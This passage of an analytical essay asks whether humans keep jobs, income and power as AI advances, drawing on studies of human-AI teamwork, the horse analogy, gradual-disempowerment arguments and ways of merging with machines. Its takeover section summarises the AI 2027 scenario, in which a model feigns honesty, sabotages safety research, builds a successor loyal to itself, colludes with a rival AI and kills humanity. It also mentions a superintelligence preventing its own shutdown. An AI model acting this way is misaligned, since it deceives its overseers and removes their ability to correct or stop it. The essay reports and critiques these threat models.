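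More machines are enough to bring this about, even if they don't get any smarter. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which governments halt AI progress at roughly the level of the best human experts. The number of AI workers keeps doubling once or twice a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The scenario follows the same logic as Restrepo's, though the figure is fictional and isn't evidence of what will happen.

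It is hard to judge how long computing power will stay scarce. Restrepo puts the world's present capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, which by his estimates of the brain's computing power equals between 1,000 and 100,000 people. That is a small number in a world of billions, but machines could replace many more workers than that, because a machine doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do somebody's job. A spreadsheet, for example, does the work of a room of clerks with almost no computing.

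### Work that needs hands

Scientists may already be in the second row of the laboratory table. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Yet nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Ideas and calculations have become easier to produce, and the bottleneck is now running physical experiments and checking results.

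Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that the tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery. The example would lead one to expect a backlog just before laboratories start to bid up the pay of people who can run experiments. The survey is weaker evidence that pay will then rise, because funders set the budgets of many laboratories, and a professor with twice as many ideas doesn't automatically have twice as much money for technicians.

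A bottleneck in testing protects people only if they do the testing. Part of the delay in biology comes from waiting for cells to grow, and a fully automated laboratory would face the same wait without employing anyone.

Manual workers would lose this advantage once there were enough robots that cost less per hour than they do. Restrepo covers physical work by assuming that computers can control whatever hardware a job requires. That is reasonable for the distant future, but it leaves out the years factories would need to build the hardware. Korinek and Suh treat robotics as partly a computing problem, since walking over uneven ground takes a machine a great deal of computation even though people find it effortless. If they are right, better AI would also bring useful robots sooner. Manual workers would probably keep their advantage longer than analysts would, but how much longer depends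 mostly on manufacturing.

### Roles that law or custom keeps human

Society could decide to leave some jobs to people even when machines can do them. Korinek and Suh borrow the term "nostalgic jobs" for such work and discuss priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep growing after full automation became possible.

Such jobs could disappear in two ways. Machines might become so much better at the work that leaving it to people would seem indefensible. If AI judges were plainly fairer and more consistent than human ones, defendants would start asking for them. Or customers might no longer be able to tell machines from people. A robot priest could even make small mistakes on purpose to pass for a person.

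Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" matters much once the alternative is good enough. He imagines an AI system that uses vast amounts of computing to diagnose sick children, and asks whether anyone would keep a child from it because it lacked that touch. The argument is convincing for medicine, but less so where customers are paying partly for the person, as at a funeral or a concert. Restrepo himself expects live performance and hospitality to remain human work for longer.

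The larger problem is that judges, priests and lawmakers are a tiny part of the workforce, so to hold up wages in general a government would have to restrict automation far more widely. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that starts doing this in year 14 of their 20-year scenario. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost everything it could have produced. Such a law would last only as long as the people it protects had the political power to keep it, and the pressure to repeal it would grow every year.

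### Judgement that is hard to check

When nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, an experienced person's opinion may be the best test available. Scientists seem to apply this kind of judgment when they use AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise the output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more expertise.

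Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, measured how well machines can make this judgement themselves. AI models generated research ideas from recent preprints, and 6,749 of the scientists who had written those preprints rated the ideas for novelty, feasibility and likely truth. Other AI models then rated the same ideas, and their ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings.

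The same study also shows how to replace the experts. Evans trained a fairly small open model on the scientists' ratings, and it beat the leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Whenever experts record a judgement, they produce training data for a model that can imitate it. The scientists also tended to favour ideas that resembled their own, so their taste may not have been the right standard. A model trained on what happened to each idea afterwards might do better than one trained on opinions, although training it would have to wait until the results were known.

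Human judgement can also lose its value if the machine becomes clearly better at a task, because a person who checks its answers may then reject good ones and let bad ones through. The checking would still look like oversight, but the results would be worse than if the person had not intervened.

### How well people and AI work together

Experiments suggest that this already happens. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

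That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, working together beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One team ran the same set-up on several tasks, including identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

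Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it do so at the wrong moments. The person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

Most of the AI in those studies was of an older kind that classifies or predicts. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers repeat the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35, though the second figure comes from only 171 results. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably got through. The review also included only peer-reviewed work,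 so the newest models are largely missing. Still, the finding is more credible because a similar shortfall appears in two nearly separate bodies of research.

Some experiments do find gains from adding a person. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone, even on questions it could not solve by itself. This result fits the pattern, because a person can add a lot to a model with that many gaps.

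These studies are much stronger evidence against complementarity within a task than between tasks. In most of the earlier experiments, a person and an AI both worked on the whole problem, and then the person chose an answer. The laboratory technician, by contrast, leaves the analysis to the AI. In the 2026 data, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the work, although the authors warn that this finding is exploratory. An employer following this evidence would give people whole tasks that they do better than AI, and would stop asking them to approve work that AI does better. As AI improves, there are fewer tasks that people do better.

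Forecasting shows how quickly people can lose their lead over AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points a question. In spring 2026 they led by 1.25, and nine of the ten individually beat every bot. By summer the lead was 0.26, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only four of the ten still beat every bot, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on a separate benchmark, AI has probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

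Professionals can still improve forecasts when bots match their skill. If people and bots make different mistakes, averaging their forecasts can beat either alone. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats everyone else's. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such benefit in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures. None of the human–AI pairings the researchers tried, including the best human with the best model, improved on the best model alone. The researchers combined the predictions only afterwards, so people and models that worked together from the start might have done better.

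### Whether chess is a fair model

For some years, people using chess programs, or "engines", could beat the best engines playing alone. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult an engine, and later "freestyle" events allowed almost any kind of help. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, played Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer, over many months. He won two games and drew the third.

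According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner in centaur chess mostly decided which engine to trust when several disagreed, rather than correcting the computer's chess. Engines then became so strong that choosing between them stopped helping. The choice mattered again when newer engines began to work on quite different principles, but by then a program was making it.

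In a LessWrong discussion, *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, one former high-ranking player argues that they do, by finding mistakes in opening books and steering their opponents into them. If so, this rarely decides a game. Correspondence players may use engines freely and can think for days, and a poster in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counts 126 draws and no wins in the world championship that began in 2022. An anonymous post is thin evidence, and people could be contributing despite the draws, because neither side can win when both play almost perfectly. Engines draw with each other so often that the organisers of their main championship start games from deliberately unbalanced positions, according to The Spectator Australia.

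Most of the economy has no such ceiling, since a medicine or a house can nearly always be better or cheaper. Chess also leaves out cost, because an engine is practically free to run and adding a person is worthwhile only if they improve its moves. Elsewhere, an employer might hire someone who is worse than the machine because machine time is expensive. For both reasons, chess makes the outlook for workers seem worse than it is.

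Playing chess professionally is also a nostalgic job. Engines are far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, but he still earns a living because spectators want to watch a person play. It is hard to see how more than a few people could support themselves this way.

The usual objection to the comparison is that the rules of chess are fixed, whereas an economy keeps producing new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are only new combinations of old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI model, for example, consists of deciding what you want, describing it, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI models existed. On this view, a machine that can do the old tasks can do a new job as soon as the job appears. That probably doesn't follow, because combining the tasks is often the hard part. Leading models that do very well on benchmarks recently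 failed Epoch AI's test of its own everyday work.

But chess did produce a new task once there were several engines, which was to choose between them. People did it well for some years, and then a program took over. For new work to keep people employed, it would have to appear faster than machines learn to do it. An intelligence explosion would make machines learn faster, but there is no obvious reason it would also speed up the arrival of tasks only people can do.

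## How inclusion could end

If machines learn new work faster than the economy creates it, people will eventually have little labour to sell. That alone would end only their inclusion through work, as retirement does now. They could also lose power, benefits or their lives if wages fell below the cost of living, or if governments and companies stopped serving people they no longer needed. A class that can't defend its position could also lose it slowly, or AI could seize control by force.

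### When wages no longer cover the cost of living

Once a machine can do a job, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, even if that is too little to live on. In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines could replace workers as they had replaced horses.

New technology was good for horses for a long time. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one within about three years, according to *learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the LessWrong forum. But passengers and freight still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, quoted in Fabius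 Maximus (2017).

Then the internal combustion engine took over nearly everything a horse could do. According to figures that the historian Matthew Lowenstein discussed with the Hoover Institution, the American horse population peaked above 25 million in 1920 and fell to about 3 million by 1970. The decline was hard to see as it happened. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

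Tractors replaced horses even though horses kept a comparative advantage in some work. In the LessWrong essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and leaving it one acre frees a fifth of the tractor's day, enough to haul 10 ton-miles. But if that haulage earns the farmer $1 and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, he is better off without the horse.

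Keeping a horse also became cheaper, because tractors reduced demand for hay, and its price halved between 1910 and 1930. But stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's own time probably didn't get cheaper as well. In the comments, the essay's author concedes that this weakens the comparison with people, because AGI might make nearly everything cheaper. The author also sketches a model in which people stay employed indefinitely if the technology that helps them work improves fast enough relative to the technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 1–2% a year and the second by 10% or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

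Land and energy are the most likely things to stay expensive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems could outbid people for both, even while the economy grows. Suppose a household spends $15 a day on food, rent and heating, which depend heavily on land and energy, and $25 on everything else. If AI cuts the $25 to $2, but demand from data centres and solar farms makes food, rent and heating four times as expensive, the household needs $62 a day instead of $40 to buy the same things.

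David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects this squeeze to come late. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), a podcast host, he described a possibly long period in which people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger, in his account, comes once that economy has doubled enough times that land or power runs short and people have to compete with machines for it.

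The weakest assumption in this argument is that people have only their wages to live on. They could also live on income from capital or on payments funded by taxes. If machines made the world economy a hundred times larger, a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole world earns today. Homeowners and farmers would also gain as land became more expensive. The people in most danger would be those who own nothing and live in a country with no AI industry to tax.

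The comparison with horses fails at the same point, because horses had no vote and owned nothing that would have let them profit from the tractor. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines, and in 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms. The population therefore probably shrank mostly because farmers didn't replace the animals that died, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children.

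These objections apply less to Lowenstein's use of the comparison, because he is less concerned with wages. He points out that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to set aside huge areas of land forever to grow their feed. An AI with its own goals would have a similar reason to take land from people, even if it bore them no ill will. This could happen only if people first lost control of the land.

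### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose that control without anybody taking it by force. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the steering, and that people underestimate it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

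Companies sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere and companies start producing for whoever has it. Each company also has a reason to let AI make its decisions, since a rival that skips human review can act faster. Employers save on social security contributions when they replace a person with a program. And people stop training for occupations they expect machines to take over, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and more reason to automate.

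A government needs people to pay taxes, work in its offices and serve in its army and police, which limits how badly it can treat them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, for example. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and policed the streets with machines would not face this limit. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore most of its citizens while it buys the loyalty of the army and the elite.

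Duvenaud thinks unemployment would give governments a further reason to restrict freedom. They can tolerate today's level of civil disobedience because most people have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, he argues, a state that let them all protest as effectively as people can now would collapse. People living on a fixed budget for state benefits would also have less reason to defend each other's rights, because a neighbour who argues well for a larger share leaves less for everyone else. Duvenaud admits that the second argument fails if people can persuade the government to increase the budget.

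The cultural argument is that AI might keep a harmful idea spreading however badly people fared, because AI, like people, can write, recommend and respond to ideas. Until now ideas have spread through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers eventually ran out of people to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists wrote about it, their articles became training data, and models from other companies would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This is thin evidence, because Sydney became famous by fascinating people. It shows that a personality can pass from one model to another through published text, but not that a culture can keep going without human interest.

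Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions could make one another worse as easily as they could correct one another. Suppose automation puts many people out of work and the government taxes AI companies to support them. The unemployed can pay their rent, but they can no longer strike or withhold taxes, and the government can stop their payments. The government depends on the companies for revenue, and the companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising against limits on automation, much as tobacco companies protected their business for decades. If most people by then get their news, advice and friendship from AI, fewer of them may object.

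The argument is weakest where it moves from institutions no longer needing people to institutions no longer serving them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Wiblin, but plantation owners needed enslaved workers and treated them appallingly. Pensioners keep their rights although employers no longer need them. So being needed is not enough to protect people, and it is not always necessary. Being needed helps when people can refuse to cooperate, but they can also have power for other reasons, such as a vote that the courts and the army respect.

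Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners are a special case, because they are the parents of people who work and workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas machines do not expect to become human. The rentier states also partly support their view, though not all countries with oil fit it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Rules that people establish while they have power can outlast the conditions that produced them, but Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their case doesn't show what would happen if they stopped.

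Another objection is that institutions may never have been organised around human flourishing. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people "fairly" well, though not completely or in every case. If governments and companies mostly served a wealthy minority before AI, ordinary people have less influence to lose than the argument suggests. They would also be less able to notice the drift and resist it, so this objection makes the forecast gloomier.

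The drift could happen even if every AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued what the people it works for want. Aligned AI could defend human interests by warning citizens that they were losing influence and by arguing their case. Duvenaud answers that competition would still push everyone in the same direction. A company's aligned AI might correctly advise it to remove people from its decisions, because a rival would otherwise do so first.

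An agreement that binds all the rivals would help, and AI might make such agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. Duvenaud wants researchers to use language models to help design better institutions. He still puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That estimate is one researcher's judgement, and it includes takeover by misaligned AI as well as gradual drift.

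### A class that cannot defend its position

Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about how institutions work. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (Tivy, 2023) begins with a self-sustaining economy in which machines can run, repair and reproduce their whole industrial base without human labour. People might help to build it because it was profitable, but afterwards they would have only unproductive roles, such as owning things, collecting taxes, bearing legal responsibility and doing jobs that custom reserves for them.

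Tivy thinks people could keep these privileges only if they had a real power advantage over the machines or the machines wanted them to have the privileges. He compares people who use superintelligent agents to control other superintelligent agents to a city that relies on mercenaries for its defence. At some point the mercenaries realise that they hold the power. He argues that even without a rebellion, classes that can't enforce their position "always get phased out over time". War speeds this up, because a country fighting to survive stops supporting anyone who doesn't help it win.

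Tivy also points to a physical danger that Kulveit and colleagues do not. Farms need breathable air and tolerable temperatures, but an automated factory can control its internal environment. Once no part of the economy depended on living people, pollution that killed them would not slow production.

Tivy's word "always" is the weakest part of his argument. Duvenaud offers the best-known historical comparison, the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud tentatively recalls that they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. English kings likewise went from nearly absolute power to being figureheads.

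These examples support Tivy's argument about power but not the argument about survival. The House of Lords could block most legislation until 1911, well over a century after industrialisation began, and many aristocratic families still own their estates. Kings kept their palaces after losing their authority. French aristocrats fared worse during the Revolution, so the outcome depended on politics as well as on which class was productive.

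English aristocrats had an advantage that humans might lack, because the manufacturers who overtook them also wanted secure property. A law that let the state seize a duke's fields would have threatened factories too. Humans would have similar protection if AI companies and AI agents relied on the same property rights they do, but not if machines could settle disputes among themselves under separate rules. Aristocrats could also invest in railways or marry into industrial families, whereas the only comparable way for humans to join the machines is to merge with them.

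Tivy argues that people would lose their place even if AI never rebelled. He accepts that aligned AI would keep supporting them, so his argument depends on alignment failing or on competition overriding it. He suspects that aligning a superintelligence may be impossible, partly because engineers normally learn by switching off a failed system and trying again, and a failed superintelligence might prevent them from doing so.

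### Sudden takeover by misaligned AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, and its "race" ending is the best-known detailed story of such a failure. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival when OpenBrain's newest model comes under suspicion.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it | Their part in AI research |
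| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the warning to the press, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | A good chance to stop |
| November–December 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the company, and officials come to trust Agent-5 | Effective oversight |
| 2028 | Agent-5 spreads through the economy and the armed forces, and new factories turn out a million robots a month by the end of the year | Many jobs, and control of weapons |
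| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor, supposedly to keep the peace | Any powerful AI that might have taken their side |
| Mid-2030 | The successor releases biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones | Their lives |

Agent-4 becomes misaligned because its training mostly rewards success at tasks, and OpenBrain can check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. It learns to look honest elsewhere. The company catches it partly by adding random noise to its workings. Noise should make a model worse at everything, but Agent-4 gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and the committee fears losing its lead to China.

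In one scenario, by 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people without real work collect a luxurious basic income. They also know they would lose any fight with the machines. In terms of benefits, they are better included than ever, but they die the following year. So a rising standard of living would not show that people were safe.

At least two of the steps are open to serious doubt. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) challenges the killing itself, arguing that the scenario gives AI superpowers to only one side. If defenders had comparable AI, they might detect a new pathogen early and protect people against it, so "bio doom" is far from certain. That is a good reply if people still have AI they can trust, but in the race ending, the AI that cures their diseases is the one that plans to kill them. Even if the weapons had failed, people would still have lost control by 2029.

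The agreement between the two AIs is the less plausible part of the scenario. The Chinese model has somewhat different aims from Agent-5 and could have exposed it. Instead it makes a deal, because the scenario assumes that both AIs would rather share the future with each other than with people. That could happen, but a single strong AI that was loyal to people, or that expected a better deal from them, might be enough to prevent the takeover. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a closer race, in which two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. With more rivals, there are more AIs that might expose a conspiracy, but each company also has less time to investigate a warning before another overtakes it.

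In the other ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down. Outside researchers help build models whose reasoning people can read, and these lead to a superintelligence aligned to senior company and government officials. The committee uses it in a way that is largely good for the world, but everybody else depends on the committee's goodwill, because an aligned AI defends the interests of whoever it is aligned to.

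In September 2026, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic warned publicly that rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that experts also worry about people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Such an attack would not require an AI to disobey anyone, and it could kill huge numbers of people without leaving AI in charge of anything. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what goals early AGIs would have, so their scenario shows how a takeover could happen but not how likely one is.

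### Surviving without influence

Even an AI that took full control might leave people alive and comfortable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong essay, treats this as a likely outcome if companies build AGI soon. People would never regain control over the future, but they could live as well as their small share of resources allowed.

People usually drive species to extinction when preserving them would be expensive or difficult, and they treat farm animals badly because they benefit from it. The essay argues that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to exploit them. Supporting them would take almost none of its resources, so it would need only a slight preference for their survival. The essay suggests AI could pick up such a preference from training on human writing. Most people would probably not want a civilisation of intelligent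 octopuses to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

One commenter objects that this balance is very fragile. If the machines valued people slightly less, people would go extinct, and if they valued people slightly more, they would share real power with them. This objection looks wrong in the long run. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation could leave Earth alone and still use almost all of that light. There is a wide range between caring enough about people to give up a billionth of the Sun's energy and caring enough to let them help run things.

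Another commenter compares Earth's sunlight to a couple of dollars of a billionaire's fortune and points out that billionaires don't give those dollars to everyone who would like them. The author replies that billionaires face countless such requests and could not grant them all, whereas there is only one humanity. This reply is convincing only if the machines have some preference for keeping people alive, though a weak one would be enough.

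The objection is stronger for the early years. Until machines can easily build in space, Earth is the only site they have, and leaving it to people would slow their growth considerably. An impatient AI might clear the planet of people rather than wait. The author accepts that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could kill everyone now alive and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. This would preserve a future of a kind for humanity, but it would not help anyone living at the time.

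Under permanent disempowerment, people would keep the benefits of inclusion, and possibly continuity, but lose power. The author measures the loss by the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach, of which people would get only a tiny share. Most people would probably care more about losing the ability to change their circumstances. If the machines decided to limit how many children people could have, nobody could overrule them. Kulveit and colleagues also count a permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe, even if living standards never fall. People who care only about comfort could disagree, and whether such a future might be good is a separate moral question.

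### Which losses need an explosion

Wages could fall below the cost of living even without an intelligence explosion, if machines became cheap enough at both mental and physical work. The number of machines could keep growing even if they stopped getting smarter. As tractors spread, the horse population took forty years to fall by 85%, but a robot that could do most jobs might spread faster than tractors did. People would have time to vote for taxes and benefits while their votes still counted.

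Gradual disempowerment involves no sudden jumps. Kulveit and colleagues think steady progress would be enough, and slow change may even be harder to resist because no single step seems worth fighting. Tivy writes that his outcome depends on who ends up stronger, so it could come slowly or quickly, and that in practice it could be very fast. Permanent disempowerment requires machines to have an overwhelming advantage, but they could take a long time to get it. The LessWrong essay even raises the possibility that the first AGIs would halt work on superintelligence for decades because they too would fear building something they couldn't control.

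Only the takeover in *AI 2027* depends on an intelligence explosion. Agent-4 can outmanoeuvre its overseers because it does a year's research in a week, while the older models that monitor it fall behind. If progress were ten times slower, OpenBrain would have more time to investigate, and other companies and governments could build comparable systems. Misaligned AI might still gain power over decades, but mainly by becoming indispensable to companies and armies, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

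An intelligence explosion would also make gradual disempowerment harder to prevent. A parliament that takes five years to reform its tax system can cope with automation that takes forty years, but not with automation that takes three. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which gradual disempowerment is only partly complete when either alignment fails or a much faster takeover follows. By then, people would already have handed over many of the jobs in which they might have stopped it.

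## Whether people could keep up by merging with machines

These losses all depend on machines improving while people stay much as they are. Transhumanists hope that people could keep their place by improving too, whether by altering their biology, connecting their brains to computers, or moving their minds into software. Any of these methods would have to work before AI got too far ahead.

### Editing genes

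Pearce made an early case for co-evolution in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). He expects parents to select embryos for intelligence and later to edit them, but he doesn't think this would cause an intelligence explosion, because the gains would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to add up. He instead puts his hopes in editing the genes of living people, with AI simulating each change beforehand.

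Researchers would need to know which genes to change, get the change into a great many brain cells, and find out what it did before making another. Pearce's own example shows how hard that could be. In 1999 Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who copied this edit could add another to dull the pain. That would be risky too, because people who can't feel pain often injure themselves without noticing, and he admits that such complications soon multiply.

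No one is known to have become more intelligent through gene editing. Pearce accepts that proper trials would take decades, and expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves instead. They could avoid ethics committees, but they would still have to wait years to learn whether an edit had harmed them. AI could shorten the design work but not much of the waiting, so by Amdahl's law the waiting would limit the overall speedup.

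Pearce also points out that humans and chimpanzees are genetically fairly close, which suggests that small genetic changes can make a large difference to intelligence. But many of those differences act while a brain is growing. To get the same effect, people would probably have to edit embryos, and an embryo edited in 2027 would not become a working researcher until about 2050. A company that releases a new AI model every six months would release 40 to 60 of them in a human generation of 20 to 30 years.

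### Connecting brains to computers

Kurzweil's fusion of humans and machines would begin with brain implants. According to Pearce, Kurzweil expects the understanding needed for uploading to arrive around the middle of the century. The closest existing technology to these implants is the brain-computer interface, which records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine.

The best-known developer of brain implants is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance reports in *The Merge* that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor by thought, and that Musk thinks he is a sign of a future in which humans and machines become one. In November 2026 American regulators allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in its research by then, Silverman (2026) reports in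 *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

China already has an implant on sale, which regulators approved in March 2026. It controls an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal injuries grip things. According to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it by November, when about 120 people in China had working implants of various kinds. BCI Intel's *BCI implant count* (2026), an unofficial tally, lists more than 200,000 people with deep brain stimulators, which treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses. Surgeons therefore routinely implant electrodes in brains, but rarely to exchange information with a computer.

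Moran (2026) reports in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* that some implants now let people who have lost their speech communicate at home at close to the speed of natural conversation. That is an enormous gain for them, but anyone who can speak can already talk to an AI model at that speed. Dictating a 2,000-word memo at 150 words a minute takes about 13 minutes, while a current model can write one in about a minute. A faster connection wouldn't help much unless the person could also think of the words faster.

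Merging with machines would require devices that write to the brain as well as read from it, in enough places to add to a person's thinking instead of just passing messages. Neuralink's present implant uses threads that displace brain tissue, so adding many more would displace more tissue. In November 2026 the company received a patent on an alternative, in which surgeons would lay laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the brain and let them grow into it. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that a camera or electrodes would read the new cells, and light would write to them. A patent doesn't show that the device works. Developers still have to show that today's simpler implants give stable signals after a year and that patients can use them at home without help.

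Production is another limit. The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push* reports that a competitor took Musk's announcement of "high-volume" manufacturing to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands and eventually perhaps tens of thousands. Even at 50,000 a year, reaching a million people would take 20 years.

### The slow part of a merged mind

Even if engineers solved all of this, a merged mind would still have a biological part running at its old speed. By Amdahl's law, that part would limit the speed of the whole mind, however fast the machine was. To keep up with AI that improved every year, the person would have to hand over more and more of the thinking to the machine, until the brain contributed almost nothing.

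A person with an implant could still be in charge of the machine, because choosing goals takes much less time than pursuing them. But she could also choose goals with a keyboard, so the implant adds little. Her authority depends on whether the machine does what she wants, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

*A path to human autonomy*, a LessWrong essay, rejects merging because it would mean compromising human values. It favors creating digital people who have those values from the start and can copy and improve themselves as AI can. They would not be limited by the speed of a biological brain, but the essay acknowledges that competition could push them to edit away their own humanity.

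Pearce objects to treating the brain as just the slow part of a merged system. If digital computers can't have unified conscious minds, the brain is the only part that experiences anything, and the rest is a tool. Many philosophers and AI researchers reject the premise because they are functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Pearce replies that functionalists cannot explain why any computation should come with experience. That is a real gap, but his own theory has one too, since he concedes that he has not shown how the experiences we actually have would arise from quantum states.

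The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that the quantum states Pearce relies on would break down in a warm brain within about 10^-13 seconds. Neurons take roughly a thousandth of a second to signal, ten billion times longer, so such states seem too brief for the brain to use. Pearce accepts that they are brief and suggests that each one is a single frame of experience, with trillions of frames a second. He would still need to show that evolution could have put them to use.

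*A path to human autonomy* argues that philosophy alone can't rule out conscious AI, and cites research that finds substantial similarities between how brains and AI systems process information. Those similarities would not persuade Pearce, who denies that information processing is enough for consciousness. Nobody can settle the question at present, and it matters most to someone deciding whether to upload her own mind. Pearce notes that a person with the record of a chess game by Kasparov can replay every move without knowing what the pieces felt like. A digital copy might likewise reproduce the uploaded person's behaviour without any of her experience.

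### Copying a brain into software

Brain emulation would replace the slow biological brain with a computer simulation. Scientists would have to map a brain's wiring, record enough of its activity to learn how its cells behave, and build a working model. They have done parts of this for very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete for nearly 40 years | Moves like a worm but can't learn |
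| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete since 2024 | Some circuits only |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small parts | None |
| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | None |

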